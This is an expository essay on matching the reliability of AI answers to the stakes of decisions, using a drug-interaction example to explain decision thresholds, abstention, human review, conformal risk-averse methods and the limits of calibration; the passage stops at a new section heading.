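# Matching the reliability of AI output to the stakes of the decision it informs

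## What it means for an AI answer to be fit for a decision

An AI answer is fit for a decision when answers of its kind are right often enough for that decision. How often is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, so the same answer can be good enough for one person and dangerous for another. Several fields deal with parts of this problem. Decision theory covers how sure someone should be before acting, machine learning has methods for measuring and controlling error rates, product regulation requires more evidence where more can go wrong, and the law of evidence determines what a court may hear.

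Suppose someone asks a language model whether a patient can take two particular drugs together. It answers that the combination is safe, and that answer has a 95% chance of being right. The same answer goes to a pharmacy student revising for an exam, a pharmacist who checks the combination in a reference database before dispensing the drugs, and a machine that dispenses them without human review.

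The student, the pharmacist and the machine all get the same answer, and about fifty in every thousand answers like it will be wrong. The student might lose a few marks, though lectures and textbooks will correct some of the errors. The pharmacist will catch them, provided the lookup really happens every time. With the machine, about fifty patients will get a drug combination that someone should have stopped. Many would come to no harm, since plenty of interactions are mild, but some could die.

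The decisions differ in their *stakes*, meaning how much is lost if someone acts on a wrong answer compared with how much is gained if the answer is right. A machine that held back every doubtful combination would also do harm, by leaving some people without medicine they need. Decisions with similar actions and similar losses from error form a *decision class*, and one reliability requirement can fit the whole class. Revising pharmacology is one class. Dispensing skin creams without review and dispensing blood thinners without review are two separate classes, even if the same machine does both.

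The stakes of an answer can also change after it is produced. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper about British policing, gives the example of an AI summary of an incident report. A summary that seems like a clerical convenience takes on higher stakes when a supervisor reads it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Relins and Birks conclude that stakes depend on the organisation in which an output circulates and are not fixed by the tool. Similarly, the stakes of the student's revision note rise if a relative who takes both drugs asks to see it.

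### Three separate questions

People arguing about whether an AI system is "reliable enough" often mix up how reliable the answer must be, how reliable it is, and who communicates this to whom.

How reliable an answer must be depends on the consequences of the decision, and one can work this out without running the model. Decision theory expresses the requirement as a *decision threshold*, the probability of being correct above which acting on an answer is better than withholding it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tie the requirement to how autonomously the system acts. A coding assistant can be useful at a 90% success rate because a person reviews its work, but the same rate, with unpredictable failures, may be unacceptable in a system that acts unattended. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic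 error per billion flight hours.

Another way to close the gap is to lower the stakes until the available reliability is enough. Two trials in Utah do roughly this, and they come close to the dispensing machine. In one, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state officials waived the rules that stood in the way, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. Agreement is only a rough measure of correctness. When a first physician asked for more information, a second often disagreed, and counting approval by either raises the figure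 to 97%. Doctors were still reviewing every case seven months after the launch. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system may not issue new prescriptions, change treatments or handle controlled substances.

The other trial gives the AI more autonomy but a much narrower range of drugs. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne, but only for treatments applied to the skin, and not for severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a plan in which a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes alone for 500 more, with a physician reviewing the results daily, and later a physician checks only a weekly sample. Doctronic's plan has a physician review prescriptions in real time for the first 250 patients, according to Stanford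 Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, which is fairly close to Doctronic's figure; the trials differ more in the harm a mistake could cause.

The reliability of an answer has to be measured. *Reliability* here means how often outputs of a given kind are correct on a given kind of case. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include behaving the same way from one run to the next. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026), Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in September 2025 on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients, asking only for major or contraindicated interactions. They compared the results with UpToDate, a reference database for clinicians.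 GPT-5 raised 726 alerts. UpToDate put 80 of those in its two most serious categories and listed no interaction for 349. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advises considering a change of treatment.

So an alert from GPT-5 matched a serious rating in the database about one time in nine. The absence of an alert was far more reliable. The patients took eight drugs each on average, which makes roughly 3,000 pairs or more in all, and on that count about 1% of the pairs without an alert were serious. But serious interactions were rare to begin with, so a program that never raised an alert would have been wrong on only about 3% of the pairs. In that ward, a model whose "safe" answers were right 95% of the time would have been less reliable than assuming every pair was safe. These rates are approximate, and the study's own counts are not quite consistent, since it reports a median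 of zero database interactions per patient but also that 84 of the 101 patients had at least one. Its headline accuracy of 65.5% measures something else, which is how often GPT-5 and the database gave the same one of two severity grades for those 84 patients.

A rate like this is an average, but the pharmacist has to judge a single answer about one pair of drugs. That requires a *confidence score*, a number the system attaches to an answer to indicate how likely it is to be correct. *Calibration* is agreement between these scores and observed frequencies, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A calibrated score can still be unhelpful. If a model attached 95% to every drug answer and 95% of them were right, its calibration would be perfect, but the pharmacist would have no idea which ones to look up. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early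 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones. The scores had also become better at separating successes from failures on simulated customer-service work, but not on a set of general assistant tasks.

A system can also *abstain*, meaning that it declines to answer or passes the case to someone else. In *selective prediction*, the system abstains whenever its confidence score falls below a cut-off. Doctronic's system did not recommend prescription renewal in 28% of cases, and reviewing physicians judged about three in ten of those refusals overly cautious. Abstaining can therefore make patients wait unnecessarily for a prescription.

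All these numbers come from cases that have already been tested. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those cases and the ones a system handles in use. A model that did well on common pairs of tablets may do worse on a drug released after the model was trained, or on an intensive-care medication list with sixteen entries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists failure on unfamiliar or unusual inputs among the documented reliability problems of AI systems.

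When one person works out how reliable an answer needs to be and another measures how reliable it is, they need to share and compare their findings before anyone acts on the answer. One way to share this information is an intended-use statement, in which a developer sets out the purposes, users and conditions for which a system is suitable. Courts have admissibility rules that determine whether they may consider a piece of evidence at all, before anyone decides how much weight it deserves. Some signals are much less informative. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, announced a "fiduciary-grade" standard for work in which "almost right" is not good enough. The announcement contains principles about sources, privacy and traceable reasoning, but no error rate that a lawyer could weigh against the consequences of a mistake.

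### Who knows what

The two facts are hard to bring together because different parties hold them. NIST, the US standards agency, observed in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life cycle often can't fully see the other parts.

In the drug case, the model's developer knows which questions it tested, how often the model was right, and which kinds of drugs it did badly on. The developer probably does not know that a pharmacy has connected the model to a dispensing cabinet. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work, knows this, as well as who reviews the output and what sort of patients come in. The user knows what the answer will be used for, so only the student can say that it is for an exam. The model receives only the conversation, including any instructions from the deployer. If those contain just two drug names and a question, the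 model receives the same text from the student and the dispensing cabinet.

A developer can write rules for a setting it cannot see. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November 2026, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in medicine and other sensitive areas without human review. On a plain reading, the student and the pharmacist may use the drug answer, but the unattended machine may not. The rule does not require measuring the model's reliability on drug pairs, which makes it workable for a company with a vast range of customers, but blunt. It also depends on the deployer recognising that its own use is high-stakes.

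Law can require the parties to pass on what they know. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes what the European Union's AI Act requires when a company builds a high-risk application, such as a tool for screening job applicants, on another company's general-purpose model. The model's provider gives documentation to the company building the application. That company gives instructions for use to the deployer, and the deployer tells the applicants what part the system played in the decision. Information about the stakes, however, starts with the deployer and the user, who would have to pass it back to the companies that built the application and the model.

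Some of what the developer knows doesn't reach the people who use the system. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency services, argues that the people selling such software may not understand how it works, and that engineers who build on a large company's model easily assume that it "works" because the company has released it. Among users, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) distinguishes institutions, which need to defend a decision afterwards, from individuals, who want to check for themselves what an answer rests on. Individuals usually have no equivalent of an institution's audit staff. The pharmacist has a database to check, but a patient who asks a chatbot the same question at home may have no other source.

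### Why a general-purpose model is harder to match

When a device is built for one task, much of this sorting happens during design. Venkatasubramanian's *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI* gives the example of a system that predicts whether a child will be in foster care two years after a first report to the authorities. Its developers know what the inputs look like, and after two years they can count how often it was right. Similarly, a conventional drug-interaction checker looks up pairs in a fixed list. It makes no mistakes on the interactions listed, though it can miss others. Because the task is fixed, the action that follows is largely fixed too, and developers can give one error rate for one intended use.

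Users set a general-purpose model's task when they type a question, after the developer has finished testing. Even within drug interactions, the form of the question affects accuracy. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, found that GPT-4o-mini chose the interacting drug from two candidates 86.6% of the time, but found the interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs only 71.3% of the time. The two other models, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B, also did worse on the lists. Part of the drop occurs because guessing would get half of the two-way choices right but fewer of the lists. All three models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, but wording still matters for newer ones. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, many models remained sensitive to paraphrasing of their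 instructions, and the latest generally showed only modest improvement.

Relins and Birks go further, arguing that open-ended output often has no agreed standard of correctness to measure against. A summary can mislead by what it leaves out even if every sentence in it is true. They argue that this also limits human review, the usual remedy, because a reviewer can find the error in a long analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or by redoing the work, and then the system has saved little effort. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there are tests for specific policing tasks.

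This argument goes too far for the drug pair. A reference answer exists, which is why Ceylan and colleagues could count disagreements, and the pharmacist's lookup takes less effort than working out the pharmacology afresh. The argument does apply when the question is whether an elderly patient's whole regimen is sensible. The answer might run to two pages, and checking it properly means doing the medication review again. How well human review makes up for an unreliable model therefore depends a great deal on whether checking an answer takes less effort than producing one.

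Venkatasubramanian is more permissive. He accepts general-purpose tools where the stakes are low or where someone can verify the output independently, which would allow the student's and the pharmacist's uses. For consequential decisions, he asks for an evaluation on the specific task, with a clear understanding of the inputs and reproducible results, and for ways to explain and contest the outcome. However, his example of a low-stakes use is summarising documents, which Relins and Birks chose to show how low stakes become high.

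A deployer can try to regain the advantages of a one-task device by restricting what the model can do. Nolla says its system cannot improvise treatments and can only choose from pathways approved in advance, so someone can at least count how often it chooses wrongly. Relins and Birks would object that a general-purpose model inside a narrow product is still a general-purpose model. They are partly right, because restricting the answers doesn't limit the variety of questions or keep the underlying model from changing. Ceylan and colleagues used the same product name and settings throughout their two weeks of testing, but they could not verify that OpenAI had kept the same version of GPT-5 behind that name.

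## How the cost of a mistake sets the required probability

In decision theory, the required probability that an answer is right can be calculated from three values. G is the gain from acting on a right answer, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong one. A is the value of withholding the answer, which is zero if nothing happens and negative if withholding does harm.

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Someone who acts on many such answers gains G in a share p of cases and loses L in the rest, so the average result is pG − (1 − p)L. Acting beats withholding when

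pG − (1 − p)L > A.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(G + L) > L + A, and dividing by G + L gives the threshold:

p > (L + A) / (G + L).

Suppose that withholding an answer has a value of A = 0 and a right answer has a value of G = 1. If a wrong answer loses 1, the threshold is 0.5. A loss of 9 raises it to 0.9, and a loss of 999 raises it to 0.999. These three losses could represent the student, the pharmacist and the dispensing machine, respectively. The pharmacist's loss is small because the database lookup catches most errors. An answer with a 95% chance of being right meets the threshold for the student and the pharmacist, but not for the machine. If the machine acted on such answers, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 999, or −49 per answer, compared with zero if it withheld the drugs.

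The numbers are illustrative, but when A = 0, only the ratio of the loss from a mistake (L) to the gain from a right answer (G) matters. A 95% chance of being right is odds of 19 to 1, so the answer is good enough for any decision in which L is less than 19 times G.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) calculates the expected loss from deciding wrongly as the distance between p and the threshold, multiplied by 1 + L. When the stakes are high, even a small shortfall in reliability therefore leads to a large loss. For the machine, that loss is 0.049 × 1,000, or 49 again. A pharmacist who ignored the 95% answer would lose only 0.05 × 10, or 0.5.

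### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked this out for machines that read printed characters, in papers from 1957 and 1970 that are reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). In the 1957 paper, Chow gives separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and weights some errors more than others, since reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine. In the 1970 paper, Chow treats all errors alike. The machine accepts its most likely reading if the probability is at least 1 − t, where t is how much worse a rejection is than a correct reading, divided by how much worse an error is than a correct reading. Substituting G, L and A gives the formula above. Rejected characters went to a second scan or to a person.

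Chow also showed that a higher threshold makes a system withhold more correct answers for each additional error it stops. An answer exactly at the threshold has that probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.9, the ten withheld answers closest to it therefore include about nine right ones and one wrong one. With a threshold of 0.999, the system withholds 999 right answers to stop one more error.

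Evaluations of language models now use the same arithmetic to score answers. Jiang's *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses a version in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so a threshold t of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a different scale, where a threshold of 0.85 means 0.15 for a right answer and −0.85 for a wrong one. Both schemes make abstaining worthwhile when p is below the threshold, but a model must still estimate its own p. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also summarises tests in which models often departed from the thresholds and penalties stated to them.

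For yes-or-no questions, a threshold below 0.5 never leads to abstention, because one of the two answers is always at least 50% likely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates a higher threshold. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

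### When withholding does harm

If going without medicine harms a patient half as much as a right answer helps, then A = −0.5. With L = 9, this lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.85. With the machine's L = 999, the threshold would hardly change. But in an emergency, withholding medicine could be disastrous. If A = −500, the machine's threshold drops to 0.499, so it should dispense the medicine when its answer is 95% likely to be right.

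The term A covers only the harm of withholding beyond the missed gain. The formula already accounts for the missed gain by giving a right answer a value of 1, so counting it again in A (A = −1) would lower the pharmacist's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. To avoid such errors, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends measuring every gain and loss from the same baseline, the situation before the decision.

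*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores models this way. A right answer earns 1 point, refusing a question that has an answer loses 2, and each of the 15,000 questions has its own penalty for error. The researchers estimated those penalties by having language models pick, from four questions at a time, the ones where failure would matter most and least. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, yet Gemini scored higher on overall utility, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini avoided more of the heavily penalized errors, and it refused 92% of the questions that called for refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. Half the test questions call for refusal, probably a far larger share than most users ask, so the ranking could well change in ordinary use.

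### Passing the case to a person

Often the alternative to an automatic answer is a person's answer. Suppose that a reviewer decides the case afresh, is right with probability h, and costs c in time and delay. Passing the case on is then worth hG − (1 − h)L − c. Putting this in place of A reduces the formula to

p > h − c / (G + L).

The system should answer alone if it is more reliable than the reviewer, or only slightly less reliable and much cheaper. With L = 9, the threshold is 0.92 for a reviewer who is right 97% of the time and costs 0.5, so the 95% answer can go out without review. With L = 999, the cost of review barely affects the threshold, and the choice depends almost entirely on who is right more often.

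The 97% reviewer would beat the machine but still lose an average of 29.5 per case, so it would be better to dispense nothing. A reviewer who is right 99.99% of the time, at the same cost, would produce an average gain of 0.4 per case. The value of h must be the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that actually arrive. If the system passes on only the hard ones, h is probably lower than the reviewer's overall accuracy.

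Looking something up differs from deciding afresh because the person acts on the answer if it passes the check and withholds it otherwise. If the check never errs and A = 0, the average result is pG − c. Checking is better than withholding when p is above c/G, and better than acting without a check when p is below 1 − c/L. When c = 0.1, the machine should look up any answer that is between 10% and 99.99% likely to be right, while the student should stop looking things up at 90%.

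In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probability thresholds for doctors choosing between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating without testing. Their formulas include the test's errors and its risks to the patient, which narrow the range of probabilities in which testing is worthwhile.

### Different errors and different cases

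The machine can fail by dispensing a dangerous pair or by blocking a harmless one. If a missed interaction is 999 times as bad as a needless block, and right decisions do no harm, the machine should block whenever the probability of an interaction exceeds 1/1,000. The 95% answer leaves a 5% chance of an interaction, so the machine should block the pair even though it is probably safe. Elkan makes the same point about a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Standards of proof in court follow a similar logic.

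Elkan's bank example also shows why one threshold cannot cover every case. The bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses 20 dollars by annoying a customer whose legitimate payment it refuses. It earns 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate payment and loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore approve a 10-dollar payment if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, but a 1,000-dollar payment only if that probability is at least 96%. A decision class has to be narrow enough for L to be roughly the same throughout, so skin creams and blood thinners need separate thresholds.

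The number of users does not change the threshold, because gains and losses grow in proportion. But considering many users at once makes it easier to notice rare losses that should be included in L. Suppose ten million students ask about drug pairs and get 500,000 wrong answers. If one wrong answer in 10,000 reaches somebody who takes both drugs, that is 50 people. If the harm to each of them is 100,000 times as bad as a student's lost marks, it adds 10 to the average loss per wrong answer. L rises from 1 to 11, and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.92. This higher threshold applies to every student, even though the risk is too small for any of them to notice.

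### When nobody knows the loss exactly

Doubling L from 9 to 18 raises the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.947, but it lowers the permitted error rate from 10% to 5.3%. The 95% answer only just passes. Once L is large, doubling it roughly halves the permitted error rate.

If L is uncertain, only its mean affects the average result. A loss that is equally likely to be 9 or 18 counts as 13.5 and gives a threshold of 0.931. A small chance of a very large loss can make up most of the mean. If the loss is 9 in 99 cases out of 100 and 9,009 in the remaining one, the mean is 99 and the threshold is 0.99. Somebody who used the typical loss of 9 would set the threshold at 0.9 and wrongly accept an answer that is 95% likely to be correct.

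Doctors face this problem when deciding whom to biopsy. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* suggests asking how many patients a doctor would biopsy, at most, to find one cancer. An answer of ten sets the threshold at a 10% probability of cancer. Doctors will give different answers, so a decision curve plots the benefit of using a model across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. If the model does more good than harm throughout that range, doctors don't need to agree on an exact threshold before using it.

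*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the result of averaging over the range depends on how one expresses the costs, because treating every value as equally likely means something different for losses than for thresholds. With G = 1, treating every loss from 9 to 99 as equally likely gives a threshold of 0.98. Treating every threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 as equally likely gives 0.96, although both ranges cover the same costs.

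The probability p is uncertain too. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence scores from data, because those scores are inexact. The inexactness matters most at high thresholds. An answer with a score of 0.999 and a true probability of 0.99 of being correct is wrong ten times as often as the score implies.

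### When an average is the wrong guide

The rule compares averages, which makes sense for a decision repeated many times, as long as later gains can make up for the losses. Some losses can't be recovered. If a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that triples the money 95% of the time and otherwise loses it all, average wealth grows by a factor of 2.85 each round, but the chance of having any money left is 36% after 20 rounds and under 1% after 100. Similarly, the safe treatment of thousands of other patients doesn't compensate a patient who dies from a drug interaction.

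A defender of averages can reply that L was too small. If L reflects how bad a death or a ruin is, the same rule gives a cautious threshold, such as the machine's 0.999. This answers much of the objection in principle, but the threshold depends on the figure chosen for a life, and any particular figure is hard to defend. A larger L also doesn't settle whether benefits to many patients can justify a serious harm to one.

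*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) compares actions by a minimum result instead of an average. The decision maker chooses a tolerable failure rate, α, and looks for the action with the highest minimum that holds with probability at least 1 − α. This minimum is known in finance as the *value at risk*. To find it, the decision maker uses a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The *max-min rule* then picks the action whose worst result across the answers in the set is best.

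Their main example is a chest X-ray, with these scores for each action:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

For a patient who is 95% likely to be healthy and 5% likely to have COVID-19, doing nothing has an average score of 9.5 and testing has an average of 4.2, so a doctor who maximises the average score does nothing. If the doctor accepts a failure rate of only 2% for this patient, the prediction set must include both conditions, because "healthy" alone would be wrong 5% of the time. Doing nothing could then score 0, while testing scores at least 4, so the max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst-case score, orders a test.

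Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the decision maker has only the set to go on, the max-min rule gives the best floor in the worst case. They also prove that, with the right sets, max-min achieves the highest average floor possible at a given failure rate, even for someone who knows every true probability. The right sets depend on the scores in the table, so the shortest possible list of diagnoses is not necessarily the most useful.

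Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), works with any model that gives a probability for each condition. For each patient, it calculates the highest floor available at each level of certainty, which generally falls as certainty rises. A single number sets how far the floor may drop in exchange for extra certainty, so the algorithm adds certainty for patients where doing so lowers the floor least. RAC adjusts this number on cases with known diagnoses until its sets of possible conditions include the true one often enough. For a new patient, it outputs a set, the max-min action and the floor. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the floors will then be lower. It also requires new patients to be statistically similar to the known cases.

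In the X-ray experiment, Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with a policy that calibrated the same image classifier and then maximised the average score. The averaging policy chose no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC, at α = 0.02, did so for fewer than 10%, and its average score was less than 5% lower. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, RAC at α = 0.05 made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users had rated 1 or 2, and its average score was 15% lower.

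The X-ray result is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks, because part of the problem lies in the scores, which Kiyani and colleagues drew up with AI assistance. With the table's scores, if COVID-19 is the only alternative to being healthy, doing nothing beats testing once the patient is 57% likely to be healthy, a threshold few doctors would accept. If a missed case scored −100 instead of 0, the threshold would be 95%, and the averaging policy would order many more tests.

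Value at risk ignores how bad the failures are. At α = 0.05, it accepts the 95% drug answer whether the other 5% of patients get a rash or die. Although it is described as risk-averse, it would let the machine dispense the drug when the averaging rule with L = 999 would not. Someone still has to choose α to suit the stakes, which can be as hard as choosing L.

### A guarantee for each action

RAC's guarantee also covers all decisions together. With α = 0.05, it allows 50 failures in 1,000 cases. If a hospital operates on 50 of the 1,000 patients, the outcome of every operation could fall below its promised floor without breaking the guarantee, provided all the other decisions met theirs.

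*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action, among the cases where that action is taken. This is harder because the prediction sets determine the actions, and the actions determine which cases the sets must cover. The paper's algorithm, AC-RAC, therefore tunes one number for each action and recomputes the actions as it goes. The theory is also weaker than for RAC, because it guarantees that the resulting policy is safe for every action but does not guarantee that it is the best policy that meets this requirement.

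On the X-ray data, at α = 0.05, AC-RAC was the only method that met the target for every action. It made fewer critical errors than RAC and had a slightly lower average floor. It also assigned some patients to quarantine, which the other methods never did.

Much of this safety seems to come from ordering tests. AC-RAC's prediction sets contained an average of 3.4 of the four conditions, and RAC's contained 3.3. Under the scores in the table, any set of three or more conditions leads to additional testing, so averages this high mean testing most patients. A hospital with few scanners or staff might not be able to test that many.

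Rare actions are also difficult, because they leave few cases for tuning. AC-RAC chose quarantine for 2.7% of the test patients. At that rate, 1,000 cases with known diagnoses would include only about 27 for tuning the number for quarantine. The guarantee still holds with so few cases, but the algorithm may be much more cautious about quarantine than α requires.

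## Which decisions a reported probability can serve

The student, the pharmacist and the dispensing machine have thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999, and the model that answers them may not be given any of these. One option is for the model to ignore the stakes and report how likely its answer is to be correct. Whoever acts on the answer then compares that probability with their own threshold. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about the same division of labour between scientists and those who act on their findings.

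### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid judging stakes, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, most people would want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had settled on that level of confidence.

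Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance depends on the stakes, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of vaccine that is probably free of active polio virus. A doctor wants to inoculate a child with it and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the batch would give one of them the wrong advice. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then reject vaccine that was good enough. Jeffrey's solution was for the scientist to give both the same probability and let each decide.

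Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and has therefore judged the evidence for that number strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, which makes it hard to say what they are doing when they report one. He conceded that this and other difficulties might be fatal to his own view, but thought they could not save Rudner's. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy-makers.

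Rudner's objection has more force when the stakes are high. Suppose the evidence can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999. The student and the pharmacist would act at either probability, so the scientist can give them either number. The machine would break even at 0.999 but lose an average of 9 per answer at 0.99. How carefully someone needs to estimate a probability therefore depends on who will use it.

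Stakes also matter earlier, in choices that the user of the final number never sees. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a study of rats given dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and which became central to regulation. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 had to vote on how to classify the slides. Counting every borderline growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needlessly strict rules, while counting none may leave the public underprotected. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved this problem, because most of the borderline growths were in rats on higher doses, whose livers were visibly damaged. Regulatory limits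 also depended on assumptions about how dioxin works, and countries that assumed there was a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

A confidence score for answers about drug combinations depends on similar choices. Somebody has to decide whether "safe" is a correct answer when a combination causes mild nausea. Jeffrey's proposal lets users set their own thresholds, but they still have to accept someone else's definition of an error.

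### What calibration guarantees

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as an error, Jeffrey's proposal still needs a probability that very different users can trust. Perfectly calibrated scores provide one, in the sense that taking them at face value gives an average result at least as good as any other rule that uses only the score, whatever the payoffs.

The proof is short. Take all the cases with the same score, v. A rule that uses only the score can't tell these cases apart, so it has to treat them alike. Suppose it takes an action that is worth R when the answer is right and W when it is wrong. Because the scores are calibrated, a share v of the answers are right, and the average result is

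vR + (1 − v)W.

A user who takes the score at face value calculates exactly this number for each possible action and picks the action for which it is highest. That action therefore also has the highest actual average. Choosing at random between actions can't beat it, since a mixture's average is never higher than that of its best action. The same reasoning applies at every other score, so the result holds across all cases.

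*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes two guarantees that a calibrated score gives its users. "No surprises" means that users get the average loss they expected, and "no regrets" means that no other rule based on the score would have done better. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes that only calibrated scores can offer both guarantees to every user. For example, if answers scored at 95% are right only 90% of the time, anyone whose threshold for acting is between 90% and 95% will act on answers they should have rejected.

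The guarantee is limited to averages. For a floor under the result, users need prediction sets like those of Kiyani and colleagues.

It also compares only rules that use the same scores, so it gives no reason to prefer a calibrated system to an uncalibrated one. Suppose half of all answers are right. One system scores every answer at 50% and is perfectly calibrated. Another scores every right answer at 75% and every wrong one at 25%. The second system is badly calibrated, because its 75% answers are always right. But users with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75 would do better with it, and no user would do worse. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives a similar case, in which a miscalibrated system is at least as good as a calibrated one for every possible decision.

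A system can also be calibrated overall but not for a particular group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a disease predictor that is wrong about patients with an uncommon medical history. These patients are too few to affect the overall figures much, but a doctor shouldn't trust the predictor for them. A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, requires the scores to be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups, though somebody still has to choose the groups.

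### A small average error that hides a costly one

Real systems are never perfectly calibrated, so developers report how far off they are. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they take the gap between each score and the share of answers with that score that were right, then average these gaps over all cases.

Suppose a model reports 99% confidence on a tenth of its cases but is right on only 90% of them, and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its expected calibration error is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, which looks excellent. The effect on users depends on their stakes. In this table, a right answer is worth 1 and withholding an answer is worth 0.

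| Loss from a wrong answer | Threshold | Choice at a score of 99% | Average result the user expects | Average result the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Act | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | Act | 0.90 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | Act | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 999 | 0.999 | Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The user with a threshold of 0.95 loses an average of 1.0 on each of these answers and would do better to ignore them. Nobody else in the table makes a wrong choice. The student is right to act even at 90%, the pharmacist breaks even, and the machine wouldn't act even at 99%. Only users with thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99 are harmed by the overconfidence.

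The average error does put an upper bound on the harm, but users have to multiply it by their own stakes to find that bound. For the 0.95 user, the difference between a right and a wrong answer is 20, so the loss from miscalibration is at most 0.009 × 20, or 0.18 per case across all the model's cases. The actual loss is 0.1. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the bound as loose and cites a measure by Hu and Wu that follows the worst loss to users more closely.

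For the dispensing machine, the multiplier is 1,000. If the model's overconfident answers had a score of 99.95% instead of 99%, the expected calibration error would rise only slightly, to about 0.01. But the machine would act on those answers and lose an average of 99 on each one. A published calibration error of 0.01 is therefore very weak evidence of whether it is safe to let the machine work alone.

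### Calibrating for known users

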